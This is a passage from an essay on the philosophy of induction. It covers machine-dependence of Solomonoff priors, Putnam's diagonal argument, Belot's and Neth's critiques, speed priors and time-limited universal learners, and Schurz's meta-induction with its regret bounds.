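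The same change of prior hardly affects a predictor that only observes. With ε at 1 per cent, the new prior still gives the original mixture a weight of 0.005, so its total log loss on any sequence is at most 7.6 bits more than the original's. The predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas the agent's actions can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it. The invariance theorem therefore preserves generality in sense (c), predicting nearly as well as any computable predictor, when the description language changes, but it has no counterpart for Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

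They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than later ones has to start relying on its prior before testing it. With extra exploration, an agent can eventually do well on average whichever machine it uses, but it must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Whether shortness does any work

Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains Solomonoff's success, even on a fixed machine, because the regret bound requires only that every rival predictor has some positive weight. He also cites a theorem that the same class of predictors results from feeding universal machines fair coin tosses, as Solomonoff did, from using a biased coin, or from mixing the rival predictors directly with any computable positive weights.

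If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty 1s has a weight of 0.12, while a shorter program of ten 0s has a weight of only one in ten billion. Yet any predictor that comes from biased tosses on one machine also comes from fair tosses on another. Sterkenburg infers that the predictors predict well because they give weight to every rival, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He had made a similar point in 2016 in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*.

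He is right about the guarantee, but any prior with a short description must give some preference to rules with short descriptions. Suppose a 200-bit program computes the prior. Anyone with this program can specify a rule of weight w with a codeword of about −log₂ w bits. A rule with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore cannot have a weight much above 2^(−800), because otherwise the program and the codeword together would describe it in fewer than 1,000 bits. A prior that favours a particular string of a million coin tosses must itself take about a million bits to describe. This argument constrains only rules far more complex than the prior, so it does not settle the order of rules that need a few dozen bits, such as "repeat the input" and the cubic rule.

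Sterkenburg also questions the use of Solomonoff induction as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation on some universal machine, because one can define a machine whose early stages run only that method. He therefore thinks that, until someone chooses a machine, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Arguments for a particular machine look to him like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

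### The search for a natural machine

A common reply is that the troublesome machines are contrived, while natural ones have short interpreters for each other. Lattimore and Hutter had natural machines in mind when they expected the constants in their error bound to be between 100 and 500 bits. A constant of 500 bits adds only 0.0005 bits per label when spread over a million binary labels. With only three examples, it can determine what the learner predicts, because changing the complexity of one rule by 500 bits changes its weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰.

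The reply also needs a definition of "natural". Müller tried to derive one from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His machine with the built-in coin tosses can run any program for the ordinary machine with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. He therefore considered a random walk among universal machines. After reading one bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. Had the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, that share would have measured how natural the machine is. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then have defined complexity without singling out any one machine.

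Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines in which each machine leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the series forever. He compares this to a computer virus.

The walk does settle within some smaller sets of machines, but then one has to choose the set. Renaming the outputs, by swapping strings according to a computable rule, turns any suitable set into another equally suitable one. Müller argues that this ambiguity would remain in any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. Goodman's puzzle and the change from y to z involve the same kind of renaming, and if Müller is right, mathematics alone cannot establish which names are right.

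One could instead choose a reference machine and admit only machines that have short interpreters to and from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects, as Leike and Hutter do, that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Judging by the interpreter lengths that Leike and Hutter calculated, the test would probably also admit machines that can ruin an agent, even if the reference machine were a natural one. With ε at 1 per cent, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run programs for the original machine with about seven extra bits. To imitate the bad machine, the original needs little more than descriptions of itself, the policy and ε, which are all short if the policy is to do nothing.

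### Simplicity relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language and don't look for a neutral one. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they hold that a learner only needs to keep up with methods accessible to it. What is accessible depends on all the information the learner already has, which they call its *information vantage point*.

They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. A pointer to the text of *Hamlet* might be the full text, a compressed file, or a short command that downloads it. For someone who has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. A larger collection is not always more useful. Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular book would be as complex as the book itself.

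In the formal version, a universal machine U runs programs that can look things up in a read-only store q, which might hold a copy of the World Wide Web. Only the bits of the program itself count in the prior. If q contains a Python interpreter, the bits counted for a Python program are those of its own code plus a short pointer to the interpreter. The learner therefore doesn't have to choose among the languages it knows. The resulting predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff's predictor with access to the store.

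Let KM^q(x) be the log loss of M^q on the data x, which is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe x with the help of q. The information that a rival's code p contains about x, beyond what q already provides, is

MI^q(p : x) = KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x)

where KM^(p,q) is the same quantity with both p and q in the store. Their Theorem 3, the full form of the sharper regret bound described earlier, states that, apart from a constant that depends only on U,

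loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x)

The last term is the information about x that q contains and p lacks.

Suppose that describing the data takes 10,000 bits with q, 9,500 with the rival's code p, and 9,000 with both. Then p contains 1,000 bits of information about the data that q lacks, and q contains 500 that p lacks. The rival can beat M^q by at most about 500 bits. A universal predictor with p in its store can run p, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The rival's loss therefore cannot be much below 9,500 bits, while that of M^q is 10,000.

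Theorem 5 limits where a rival's additional information could come from. If a program r, which can consult q and toss coins, writes the rival's code, then the code's additional information about the data is, on average, at most the length of r in bits plus a constant. This is because M^q includes a program that runs r and uses whatever r writes, and each bit of r only halves that program's weight.

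A program could still write an excellent rival by luck, but by the same theorem, its chance of exceeding the limit by k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A 100-bit program therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of writing a rival with 120 bits of additional information, again ignoring the constant.

If an engineer is a computable process and q contains everything she knows, she is very unlikely to design a predictor that does much better than M^q. She can improve M^q only by adding facts to q.

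### A more modest claim

This deals well with machines that someone has rigged to suit the data. Müller's machine contains a million bits of information about the coin tosses. Before the tosses, someone could have built it only by luck, with a probability of one in 2^(1,000,000), so a learner gives up no realistic advantage by using a different machine.

The proposal still requires choosing a machine. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a finite store is just another universal machine, and that their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. The choice of U also matters. If U ran useful programs only when they began with a million 0s, every pointer into the store would be more than a million bits long. They recommend choosing U so that the useful interpreters are short, and they think the exact choice matters little after that. This is sensible, but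 it relies on a judgment about which machines are natural.

A predictor can also have data in its store without predicting that new data will resemble it. If a sequence begins with a million 0s, Solomonoff's predictor becomes almost certain that the next symbol is 0. If the million 0s are in the store instead, the probability it gives to a 1 as the first symbol of a new sequence stays above a fixed level, no matter how many 0s the store holds. The theorem compares it with rivals on the new data only, and "always 1" is as accessible a rival as "always 0".

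The theorem is therefore of little use on small problems. A blind guess about the label of 0 takes about 4.2 bits, and the constant in Theorem 3 may well be larger. The theorem gives no reason to answer 0 instead of 9.

If one learner has "green" as a basic word, another has "grue", and each can define the other's word in 30 bits, neither will ever lose much more than 30 bits relative to the other. The second learner may incur this whole loss just after the date in the definition of "grue", when emeralds turn out to be green, and it will then change its predictions. Before that date, the limit on the loss gives neither learner a reason to think that the other is mistaken.

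The guarantee also holds only for log loss, which penalizes a wrong prediction less if it was made with less confidence. If M^q must predict either 0 or 1 each time, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong, although either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, because constructing it requires computing M^q, which no computer can do.

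I conclude that they have replaced the claim that a single prior suits every kind of structure with the weaker claim that no method within a learner's reach will do much better than M^q. The weaker claim could be true even in a world where nothing is predictable, and they say they cannot be sure M^q will predict accurately. It strengthens the case for generality in sense (c), because the regret is now small against specialised rivals built from knowledge the learner shares. It does not establish generality in sense (d), which means being good on the problems found in our world.

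The evidence for (d) from compression holds up fairly well against the objection about language. Compressible strings are rare on every universal machine, so compression is evidence against randomness if the machine was chosen before anyone saw the data. Goldblum and colleagues compressed their labels with Python programs, and nobody designed Python with those labels in mind, so their results are good evidence that the labels are not random, even though another language would have given different lengths. But people developed Python's numerical libraries, and neural networks too, while working on problems from this world. The short descriptions may owe as much to what people had already learned about such problems as to any simplicity that a learner could recognise without that knowledge.

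## What limits on computation take away

Solomonoff's predictor is general in sense (c), nearly as good as any computable predictor, but no computer can run it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of induction, proved that no program can achieve the same generality. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and showed that no method meets both conditions.

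### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any program that reads a string of bits and gives a probability that the next bit is 1. The following steps produce a sequence that it never learns:

1. Write a 0.
2. Run the program on the sequence so far.
3. If it gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

Laplace's rule of prediction gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits, k of which were 1s. After the first 0 this is 1/3, so the next bit is a 1. After 01 it is 1/2, so the next bit is a 0. Continuing this way produces 010101 and so on without end. Laplace's rule depends only on how many 1s there have been, so its probabilities settle near 1/2 and it never learns the alternation. A rule that also counts how often each bit follows a 0 or a 1 would learn this sequence, but the same four steps produce another sequence that defeats that rule.

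The sequence is computable, because each step only requires running the program and comparing two numbers. (If the program can only approximate its probabilities, we can choose a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.51, and the argument still works.) Every bit after the first had probability at most 1/2, so the program's log loss is at least 999,999 bits after a million bits. A rival that computes the sequence has zero log loss. Sense (c) allows only a fixed amount of regret against each rival, but here the regret grows without limit.

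Adding the missed sequence to the mixture repairs the predictor for that sequence, but the repaired predictor misses another. If it gives half its weight to the old program and half to the missed sequence, it loses at most one bit on that sequence, and at most one bit more than the old program on any other. But it is also a program, so the four steps produce a sequence that it misses. The same is true of a program that generates an endless series of predictors, each of which repairs the one before, and mixes them all. Putnam concluded that there is no cleverest learning machine, because one can always build a better one.

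The argument also limits what a short predictor can learn. A program for the missed sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines, so a predictor of 10,000 bits fails on some sequence of complexity barely above 10,000 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether an elegant computable method could at least learn every sequence in a large set of simple ones. He notes that powerful general methods such as the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which many file compressors use, learn some complex sequences but not others.

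Putnam's argument does not apply to Solomonoff's mixture because the mixture includes programs that never finish. Running all programs in parallel gives an estimate of M(x), the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and this estimate can only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers can rise, so the estimated ratio can move either way, and nobody can tell how close it is to its final value.

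Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, another program could use it to write 1s until the approximation showed that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s would end, because a predictor that learns all computable sequences must give another 1 a probability above 1/2 after enough 1s. The result would be a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s to which the predictor gave a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that it learns all computable sequences.

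A person who has to make a prediction today must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

### How common the failures are

Putnam's argument gives one failure for each program. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, compares the number of failures with the number of successes. His learners watch an infinite sequence of bits. Some guess the next bit, and succeed if they eventually stop making errors or, by a weaker standard, if their share of wrong guesses shrinks to zero. Others give probabilities for data from an unknown random source, with three standards for how closely their forecasts must approach the true probabilities. Belot applies each of the five standards to learners and sequences of any kind, then to computable learners only, and then to computable learners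 with computable sources.

Under the stricter standard for guessers, a counting argument shows that a learner fails on almost all infinite sequences. Once the learner has stopped making errors, every later bit equals its guess, so the bits before that point determine the rest. Each sequence on which it succeeds therefore corresponds to a finite string. The finite strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number.

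The weaker standard allows as many successes as failures in this sense, but the successes still form a *meagre* set. Belot explains the term with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. If the sequence has 1,000 bits on the second player's turn, that player can add 1,000 more that all contradict the learner's guesses, so that at least half of the guesses are wrong. Doubling the sequence this way on every turn keeps the share of errors from shrinking to zero.

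The case in which both the learner and the sequence are computable matters most for sense (c), because for every computable sequence there is a program that predicts it perfectly. In this case, the sequences on which the learner succeeds are as numerous as those on which it fails, and ordinary meagreness doesn't distinguish them. Belot shows that the successes are still meagre under a definition that takes computability into account. A computable learner therefore fails on typical computable sequences, which a computable rival can predict, so Putnam's sequence is not unusual.

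But "typical" here does not mean "probable". The sequences in which the share of 1s approaches one half also form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. An advantage of Belot's results over Wolpert's is that they require no prior over problems. But without a prior, they do not show how often a learner would fail on the sequences people meet, which is what sense (d) concerns.

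### Whether an unreachable ideal is useful

Two objections to Solomonoff induction are that its prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. The standard answers are that predictions from different machines converge, with probability 1, as data accumulate, and that computable approximations to the prior exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders cannot give both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

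The convergence theorem applies to priors that agree on which events have probability zero. Solomonoff's priors do, since each gives every other a positive weight. But a computable prior gives its own Putnam sequence probability zero, because each further bit cuts the probability of the sequence so far to about half or less. Another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability, so two computable priors can fail to meet the theorem's condition.

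If a prior assigns every bit the probabilities of a fair coin toss, its Putnam sequence consists entirely of 0s. A second prior gives half its weight to that sequence and half to coin tosses. After twenty 0s, the second prior gives odds of about a million to one that only 0s will follow, while the first gives this a probability of zero, and still does after a billion 0s. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example: if one prior gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under another, it must also give positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they receive the same data.

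If one accepts only approximations that agree on what has probability zero, they will all rule out the same computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid exactly this kind of assumption about the world. One could also say that a reasoner's real prior is Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only tools for calculating with it, but Neth doubts that any physical system, human or artificial, can have a prior it cannot compute.

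The disagreement between approximations is less serious in practice than he suggests. Averaging the probabilities that two approximations assign to whole sequences gives a predictor whose total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better one. The other half of the dilemma remains, because the average is also computable and so fails on some computable sequences.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can guide people who never reach it. Perfect chess would require a search that no computer could finish, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with an approximation. Quantum electrodynamics is too hard to apply directly to most molecules, so scientists use simpler methods such as the Hartree-Fock approximation. People solve Rubik's cubes without finding the shortest solution. They admit that useful approximations may be more likely when the ideal is merely infeasible,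 as with perfect chess and the shortest solution to a cube, than when it is incomputable.

Sterkenburg objects that every computable approximation lacks universal reliability, the one property that made the ideal attractive, and that the theory gives no guidance on which approximations do better in the short run. A result in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) supports him. Suppose that, on data drawn from Solomonoff's mixture, a predictor's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by a small amount η. A source with a complexity of K bits makes up about 2⁻ᴷ of the mixture, so the predictor can do very badly on that source with little effect on its average loss. In the worst case, its total error on the source is on the order of η × 2ᴷ. For η = 0.01 and K = 40, this is about 11 billion, ignoring constants, while the corresponding bound for Solomonoff's own predictor is about 14. One can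 hope that a network trained on samples from such a mixture will be close to the ideal on average, but this guarantees good predictions only for very simple sources.

### Simple functions that nobody can learn

A computable method may still take longer than the age of the universe to run. Low Kolmogorov complexity is not enough to make learning feasible, and cryptography provides the standard example.

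A *pseudorandom function* is a short program that uses a secret key, perhaps 128 bits long, to quickly turn any input into a label, 0 or 1. Cryptographers assume that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, cryptographers can construct pseudorandom functions whose labels can't feasibly be told from coin tosses without the key. An efficient learner that predicted unseen labels with even 51 per cent accuracy would provide a way to tell these labels from coin tosses. Out of 100,000 labels, it would get about 51,000 right if they came from the function, but about 50,000, give or take a few hundred, if they came from a coin.

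Yet such a function is simple. Suppose the program and its key take 2,000 bits, and a learner sees the labels of a random tenth of about a million inputs. With the constants used earlier, Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees that a learner which picks the simplest labelling that fits would be wrong on at most 3.6 per cent of the rest. The examples contain more than enough information to identify the key, since after 150 labels the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million. But the only known way to find the right key of a good pseudorandom function is essentially to try them all, which at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

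The reply to the no-free-lunch theorems therefore works only if real problems have short descriptions and a learner can find those descriptions, or something nearly as good, in a reasonable time. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues support both conditions for the datasets they used, because ordinary training found the networks that compressed the labels.

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, with such cases in mind. For an observer with limited time, a million pseudorandom bits expanded from a 128-bit key are almost pure randomness, and epiplexity counts them as such. It also counts the unpredictable part of chaotic systems, such as the weather, as random.

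The time limit also resolves what Finzi and colleagues describe as apparent paradoxes in the classical theory, in which processing data by a fixed rule cannot add information and the order of the data makes no difference. Suppose a sequence contains two large prime numbers and their product. The product is easy to predict if the primes come first, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes means factoring it, which may be infeasible. An observer with unlimited time would find the two orders equally informative. Epiplexity comes with no bound on prediction errors, however, and Finzi and colleagues propose it as a guide to choosing training data, not models.

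### Priors with a time limit

Putnam's argument does not rule out a computable predictor that competes only with a limited class of rivals. Such a predictor must lie outside the class, because otherwise another member could predict the sequence that Putnam's method constructs to make it fail. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) constructs one for the primitive-recursive predictors, roughly those whose programs set the number of repetitions of each loop before it starts. These programs always finish, so a computer can list them and mix their predictions, but the mixture is not primitive-recursive.

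Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) limits running time more directly by giving low probability to strings that take a long time to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies it and a variant that divides a program's usual weight, 2⁻ᴸ, by the number of steps the program takes to print the data. A program that takes a million steps is then penalised about as much as if it were 20 bits longer.

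They prove that Schmidhuber's prior learns every deterministic sequence that a program can compute in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. It is not known whether the prior also learns random sources. Their variant does, as long as a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. No program can compute either prior in polynomial time, as Putnam's argument suggests. The general bound on the variant's computation time is doubly exponential. If n symbols took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, ten symbols would take about 10³⁰⁸. For sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, the bound falls to exponential, which is still far too slow for long sequences.

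Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, obtains a fast universal learner for the more usual setting, in which the examples are independent draws from one source. With n examples and a time limit chosen in advance, the learner

1. lists the first log n Turing machines, in order of length;
2. runs each of them on 99 per cent of the examples until the time limit;
3. tests the resulting rules on the other 1 per cent and keeps the best.

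This takes only slightly longer than the time limit. For any source and any rival that runs within the limit, once n is large enough, the learner's expected error is at most the rival's error with 99 per cent of the data, plus a term that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. With a million examples, that term is two or three percentage points. The rival could be a method that nobody will discover until 2035, or the language model GPT-3 further trained on the examples.

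"Large enough" can mean an impractically large number of examples, because the learner tries the k-th machine only when it has about exp(k) of them. With 10⁸⁰ examples, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, it would try fewer than 300 machines, none with a description longer than eight bits. It would eventually learn a pseudorandom function too, since some machine has the key built in, but it would have seen every possible input long before it tried that machine. Nakkiran stresses that the method is useless in practice and takes it as a warning against judging learners only by their behaviour in the limit.

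Nakkiran also explains why the result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. In the worst-case theorem, the bad source is chosen after the learner and the number of examples are fixed. He instead fixes the source and the rival first, then lets the number of examples grow.

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a result that requires far fewer examples in favourable cases and does not need them to be independent. Inputs arrive one at a time from an unknown process, which can be any program that generates them within a known polynomial time limit. The learner predicts each label and then sees the right one. The labels follow a fixed rule from a class that the user has chosen. The *VC dimension* d of the class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for rules that give a number the label 1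 if it lies above some cut-off and 0 otherwise, because no such rule can give the lower of two numbers the label 1 and the higher one the label 0.

Even these cut-off rules are impossible to learn if an opponent chooses the inputs. The opponent can always present a number midway between the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, then declare the learner's guess wrong. A process with a short, fast program cannot keep producing such inputs for every cut-off. The learner draws practice inputs from a universal simulator, a time-limited analogue of Solomonoff's mixture that imitates every such process to some extent. It lists all the ways rules in the class could label these inputs, trains a predictor on each labelling, and relies most on the predictors that have done best so far.

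If the shortest sufficiently fast program for the process has K bits, the number of errors over T rounds is at most of the order of

d log T + d K² 2ᴷ

and for a fixed d the running time is polynomial in T. With K at 20 and d at 1, the second term is about 420 million, so the guarantee is empty until there have been more rounds than that. Voitovych and colleagues also give a version in which this term is only about dK, or 20 in the example, but its running time is exponential in T. Kolmogorov complexity can thus appear in the bound as a modest cost in errors if time is no object, or as an exponential one if the learner has to be fast.

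This guarantee allows the inputs to be pseudorandom, because the learner doesn't have to predict them. The theorem also formally covers pseudorandom labels, since the class of all pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys has a VC dimension of at most 128. But the algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit any given labels, which here would mean finding the key. The true rule must also belong to the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, a learner that can only draw complete sequences from a simulator may keep making errors at a constant rate, even with cut-off rules. A simulator that could continue the actual sequence from any point would remove this problem, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient program can do that for the universal simulator. So the inputs can come from almost any process that a computer could feasibly imitate,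 but the user still has to supply a class of rules that contains the right one and is easy to search.

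## Whether experience can justify the assumption of simplicity

The guarantees for simplicity priors are useful only if our world's problems have short descriptions. We cannot prove this mathematically, but experience may support it. Simple explanations have worked well in physics, medicine and machine learning, so it seems reasonable to expect them to work on the next problem.

This argument is circular in the way Hume described. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1957 point that people with the opposite habit can defend it in the same way. Suppose someone always prefers complicated explanations and expects the future to reverse the past. Complicated explanations have mostly failed so far, so by this person's own standard they should succeed from now on. Each habit passes when judged by its own standard, so we cannot use this test to choose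 between them.

A more careful version of the argument counts only predictions of new cases as evidence. If several theories predict the result of an experiment that nobody used in building them, scientists expect the most accurate one to also do best on other new experiments. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) describes this as a central assumption of science. Cross-validation applies the same idea to learners. This version rules out theories that merely fit old data, but it still relies on inferring future success from past success.

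Goodman's puzzle also applies to the choice between learners. A learner that always prefers short programs has the same record so far as one that prefers short programs until 2030 and long ones afterwards, so any support from that record applies equally to both.

### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues state this circularity as a theorem. Suppose there are N problems, each with n inputs and k labels, and a learner has seen the complete target functions of the first m. (This is generous, since real learners rarely see even one.) Each remaining problem could have any of the kⁿ possible functions as its target, so k^((N−m)n) continuations of the series fit what the learner has seen. Any given function is the next target in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of these continuations.

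The proof treats the whole series as a single problem. It numbers the kⁿ functions and considers the rule that maps each problem's position in the series to the number of its target function. This rule has N inputs, each with kⁿ possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. The counting argument for ordinary problems then applies unchanged.

There are 256 functions from three-bit inputs to two labels. Suppose that in a series of 100 problems, the first 90 all had the target "copy the first bit". The series can continue in 256¹⁰ ways, and the next target is "copy the first bit" in 256⁹ of them, or one in 256. Once the learner has seen the labels of five of the eight inputs in the 91st problem, eight functions still fit. Each is the target in equally many continuations, so the 90 solved problems don't help the learner predict the other three labels.

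Evolution started without knowledge and produced animals that learn well, but selection can still depend on a prior. In the evolutionary model of Ebtekar and colleagues, creatures with fixed rules die after a wrong response, and selection does exactly what Bayes' rule does, with the starting population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior. Suppose the right response is to repeat the input, a number from 0 to 18, and every possible rule is equally common at the start. One creature in 6,859 survives the tests on 4, 8 and 11, and only one in nineteen of these survivors passes a test on a fourth number, the same as by chance.

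Selection cannot create a useful bias in a uniform population, but it can greatly amplify even a slight one that is already present. Suppose one creature in a million repeats the input and the rest follow random rules. After tests on six different numbers, about 98 per cent of the survivors repeat the input, and nearly all of them pass the seventh test. But if those one-in-a-million creatures followed the cubic rule instead, they would pass the tests on 4, 8 and 11 and die on the next new number.

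Ebtekar and colleagues propose a chemical bias towards simple rules. This bias may explain how animals came to learn well, but it does not justify expecting the same bias to suit problems that the animals' ancestors never faced.

Experience can still help if a single fixed source produces all the problems, because past problems then carry information about future ones. Giving every series of problems equal weight amounts to assuming that each target is a separate draw from the uniform prior, unrelated to the others. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) study systems that recommend algorithms for new tasks drawn independently from the same distribution as earlier ones, and ask when such a system can "in some sense" defeat the no-free-lunch theorem. If the system chooses among ten methods by their average error on 1,000 past tasks, then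 by a bound like the one for cross-validation, its expected error on a new task is at most about 3.4 percentage points above that of the best method.

The learner doesn't need to know anything about the source beforehand. Averaging evenly over all priors, as Wolpert does, gives the uniform prior for a single problem, but not for a series of problems that all come from the same unknown prior. If c of the first m targets were a particular function, the average gives a probability of (c + 1)/(m + 256) that the next target is also that function. If all of the first 90 targets were "copy the first bit", this probability is 91/346, or 26 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent under the uniform prior.

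But this does little to justify assuming simplicity. Under the same average, "copy the second bit" has a probability of 1/346, the same as every other function that has not yet occurred, however irregular. To expect a new simple target because past targets were simple, a learner must already treat simple functions as a group whose members tend to occur in the same world. Past problems can then support or undermine that grouping, but they give no reason to prefer it to the countless other ways of grouping functions.

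### Assuming that there is some structure

Learning from experience requires an assumption, so one can look for the weakest sufficient one. In 2005 Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost proposed what they called the weak assumption of machine learning. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, this is the assumption that the process that presents us with learning problems makes some of them more probable than others. Giraud-Carrier and Provost argued that everyone already accepts this, so the no-free-lunch theorems need not trouble researchers. *Do you believe in induction?*, a blog post about a talk by Provost, calls the theorem "the most complicated way we know of" to say that learning requires a bias.

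The weak assumption, that the real distribution over problems is non-uniform, is hard to deny, and Wolpert accepts it. But it does not favour any particular learner, because the distribution would also be non-uniform in a world where anti-cross-validation works.

Giraud-Carrier and Provost also stated a strong assumption, that the distribution is "explicitly or implicitly known, at least to a useful approximation". This would justify a choice of learner, but it assumes the knowledge in dispute. An intermediate assumption is that past and future problems come from the same lasting source, which allows a learner to acquire some of that knowledge from experience. This assumes much more than non-uniformity, and is close to the principle that the future will resemble the past, which Hume thought nobody could justify. It is also hard to say what single source would produce both flight delays and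 protein shapes, or with what probabilities.

Rathmanner and Hutter recognise that an appeal to past success is circular. They propose a different minimal assumption, that the data have some structure, without saying which. In their view, anyone who hopes to learn must assume at least this much. This assumption is more useful than the weak assumption because Solomonoff's prior gives weight to every computable pattern. If any of these patterns generates the data, his predictor makes a limited number of mistakes.

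The assumption is so weak because it places no limit on how complex the structure may be. A sequence whose shortest program has ten million bits is structured, but the guarantee allows a mistake on nearly every one of its first ten million symbols. A pattern that holds until 2030 and then changes also counts as structure. To promise success with the data people have, Rathmanner and Hutter would have to assume that the structure is simple compared with the amount of data, which the appeal to experience was meant to show.

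### Following the best record

Schurz distinguishes *reliability*, which means predicting better than chance by some margin, from *optimality*, which means doing at least as well as any alternative. A method can be optimal even in a world where all methods do badly. He does not try to prove that induction will succeed. Nobody can prove reliability in advance, because there are possible worlds in which every method fails. Some philosophers have tried to show that such worlds are rare. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that the no-free-lunch theorems refute one such attempt, which claims that far more sequences of events are friendly to induction than unfriendly.

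Hans Reichenbach tried to show in 1949 that ordinary induction is the best available method. His argument failed because it could not rule out a better method, such as trusting a clairvoyant whose visions come true. Schurz's answer is *meta-induction*, which chooses among prediction methods by their past success. If a clairvoyant predicted better than scientists, a meta-inductivist would start to follow the clairvoyant.

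The simplest form is to copy whichever method has the best record so far, but this can fail badly. Suppose that whichever of two forecasters is ahead always gets the next prediction wrong, while the other gets it right. (When they are level, the first counts as ahead.) They take turns in the lead, so each is right half the time, but someone who copies the leader is always wrong.

Schurz's preferred method predicts a weighted average of all the forecasts. With m methods and n rounds completed, a method with a total score of S has the weight

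exp(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

The score for each round is 1 minus the loss, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one of ten methods has 80 points after 100 rounds and the other nine have 60 each. The leader then has about 5,000 times the weight of each of the others, so the average is almost identical to the leader's forecast. With the two forecasters who take turns, the weights stay nearly equal, so the average stays near the middle and loses only slightly more than either of them.

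Schurz's guarantee is that after n rounds the method's average score is below that of the best method by at most

1.77 × √(ln m / n)

With ten methods, the bound is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.85 after 100,000. It holds for every sequence of events, even if an opponent chooses the events and some of the methods are designed to mislead the meta-inductivist.

The argument is simplest if n is known in advance and η stays fixed. Give each of the m methods a weight of 1, and after each round multiply its weight by exp(−η × its loss). If the average forecast has a loss of ℓ in a round, one can show that the total weight shrinks at least by the factor exp(−ηℓ + η²/8). After n rounds, the total is therefore at most m × exp(−ηL + nη²/8), where L is the total loss of the average forecast. The best method, with a total loss of L*, still has a weight of exp(−ηL*), and the total cannot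 be smaller than this one part of it. Taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(n ln m / 2), or about 0.71 × √(ln m / n) per round. The constant rises to 1.77 because Schurz's method has to adjust η as it goes, since the number of rounds isn't known in advance.

A meta-inductivist cannot give an average forecast such as 0.7 if each answer must be yes or no. Schurz's solution is a group of k meta-inductivists who divide their answers in roughly that proportion. This adds at most 1/(2k) to their average regret, or one percentage point for a group of 50.

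The guarantee covers only *accessible* methods, whose forecasts and records the meta-inductivist can see. Putnam showed that for any program there is a better one on some sequence, but the better program is of no use if nobody has access to it. If someone discovers it, the meta-inductivist can add it to the pool. The pool can grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially.

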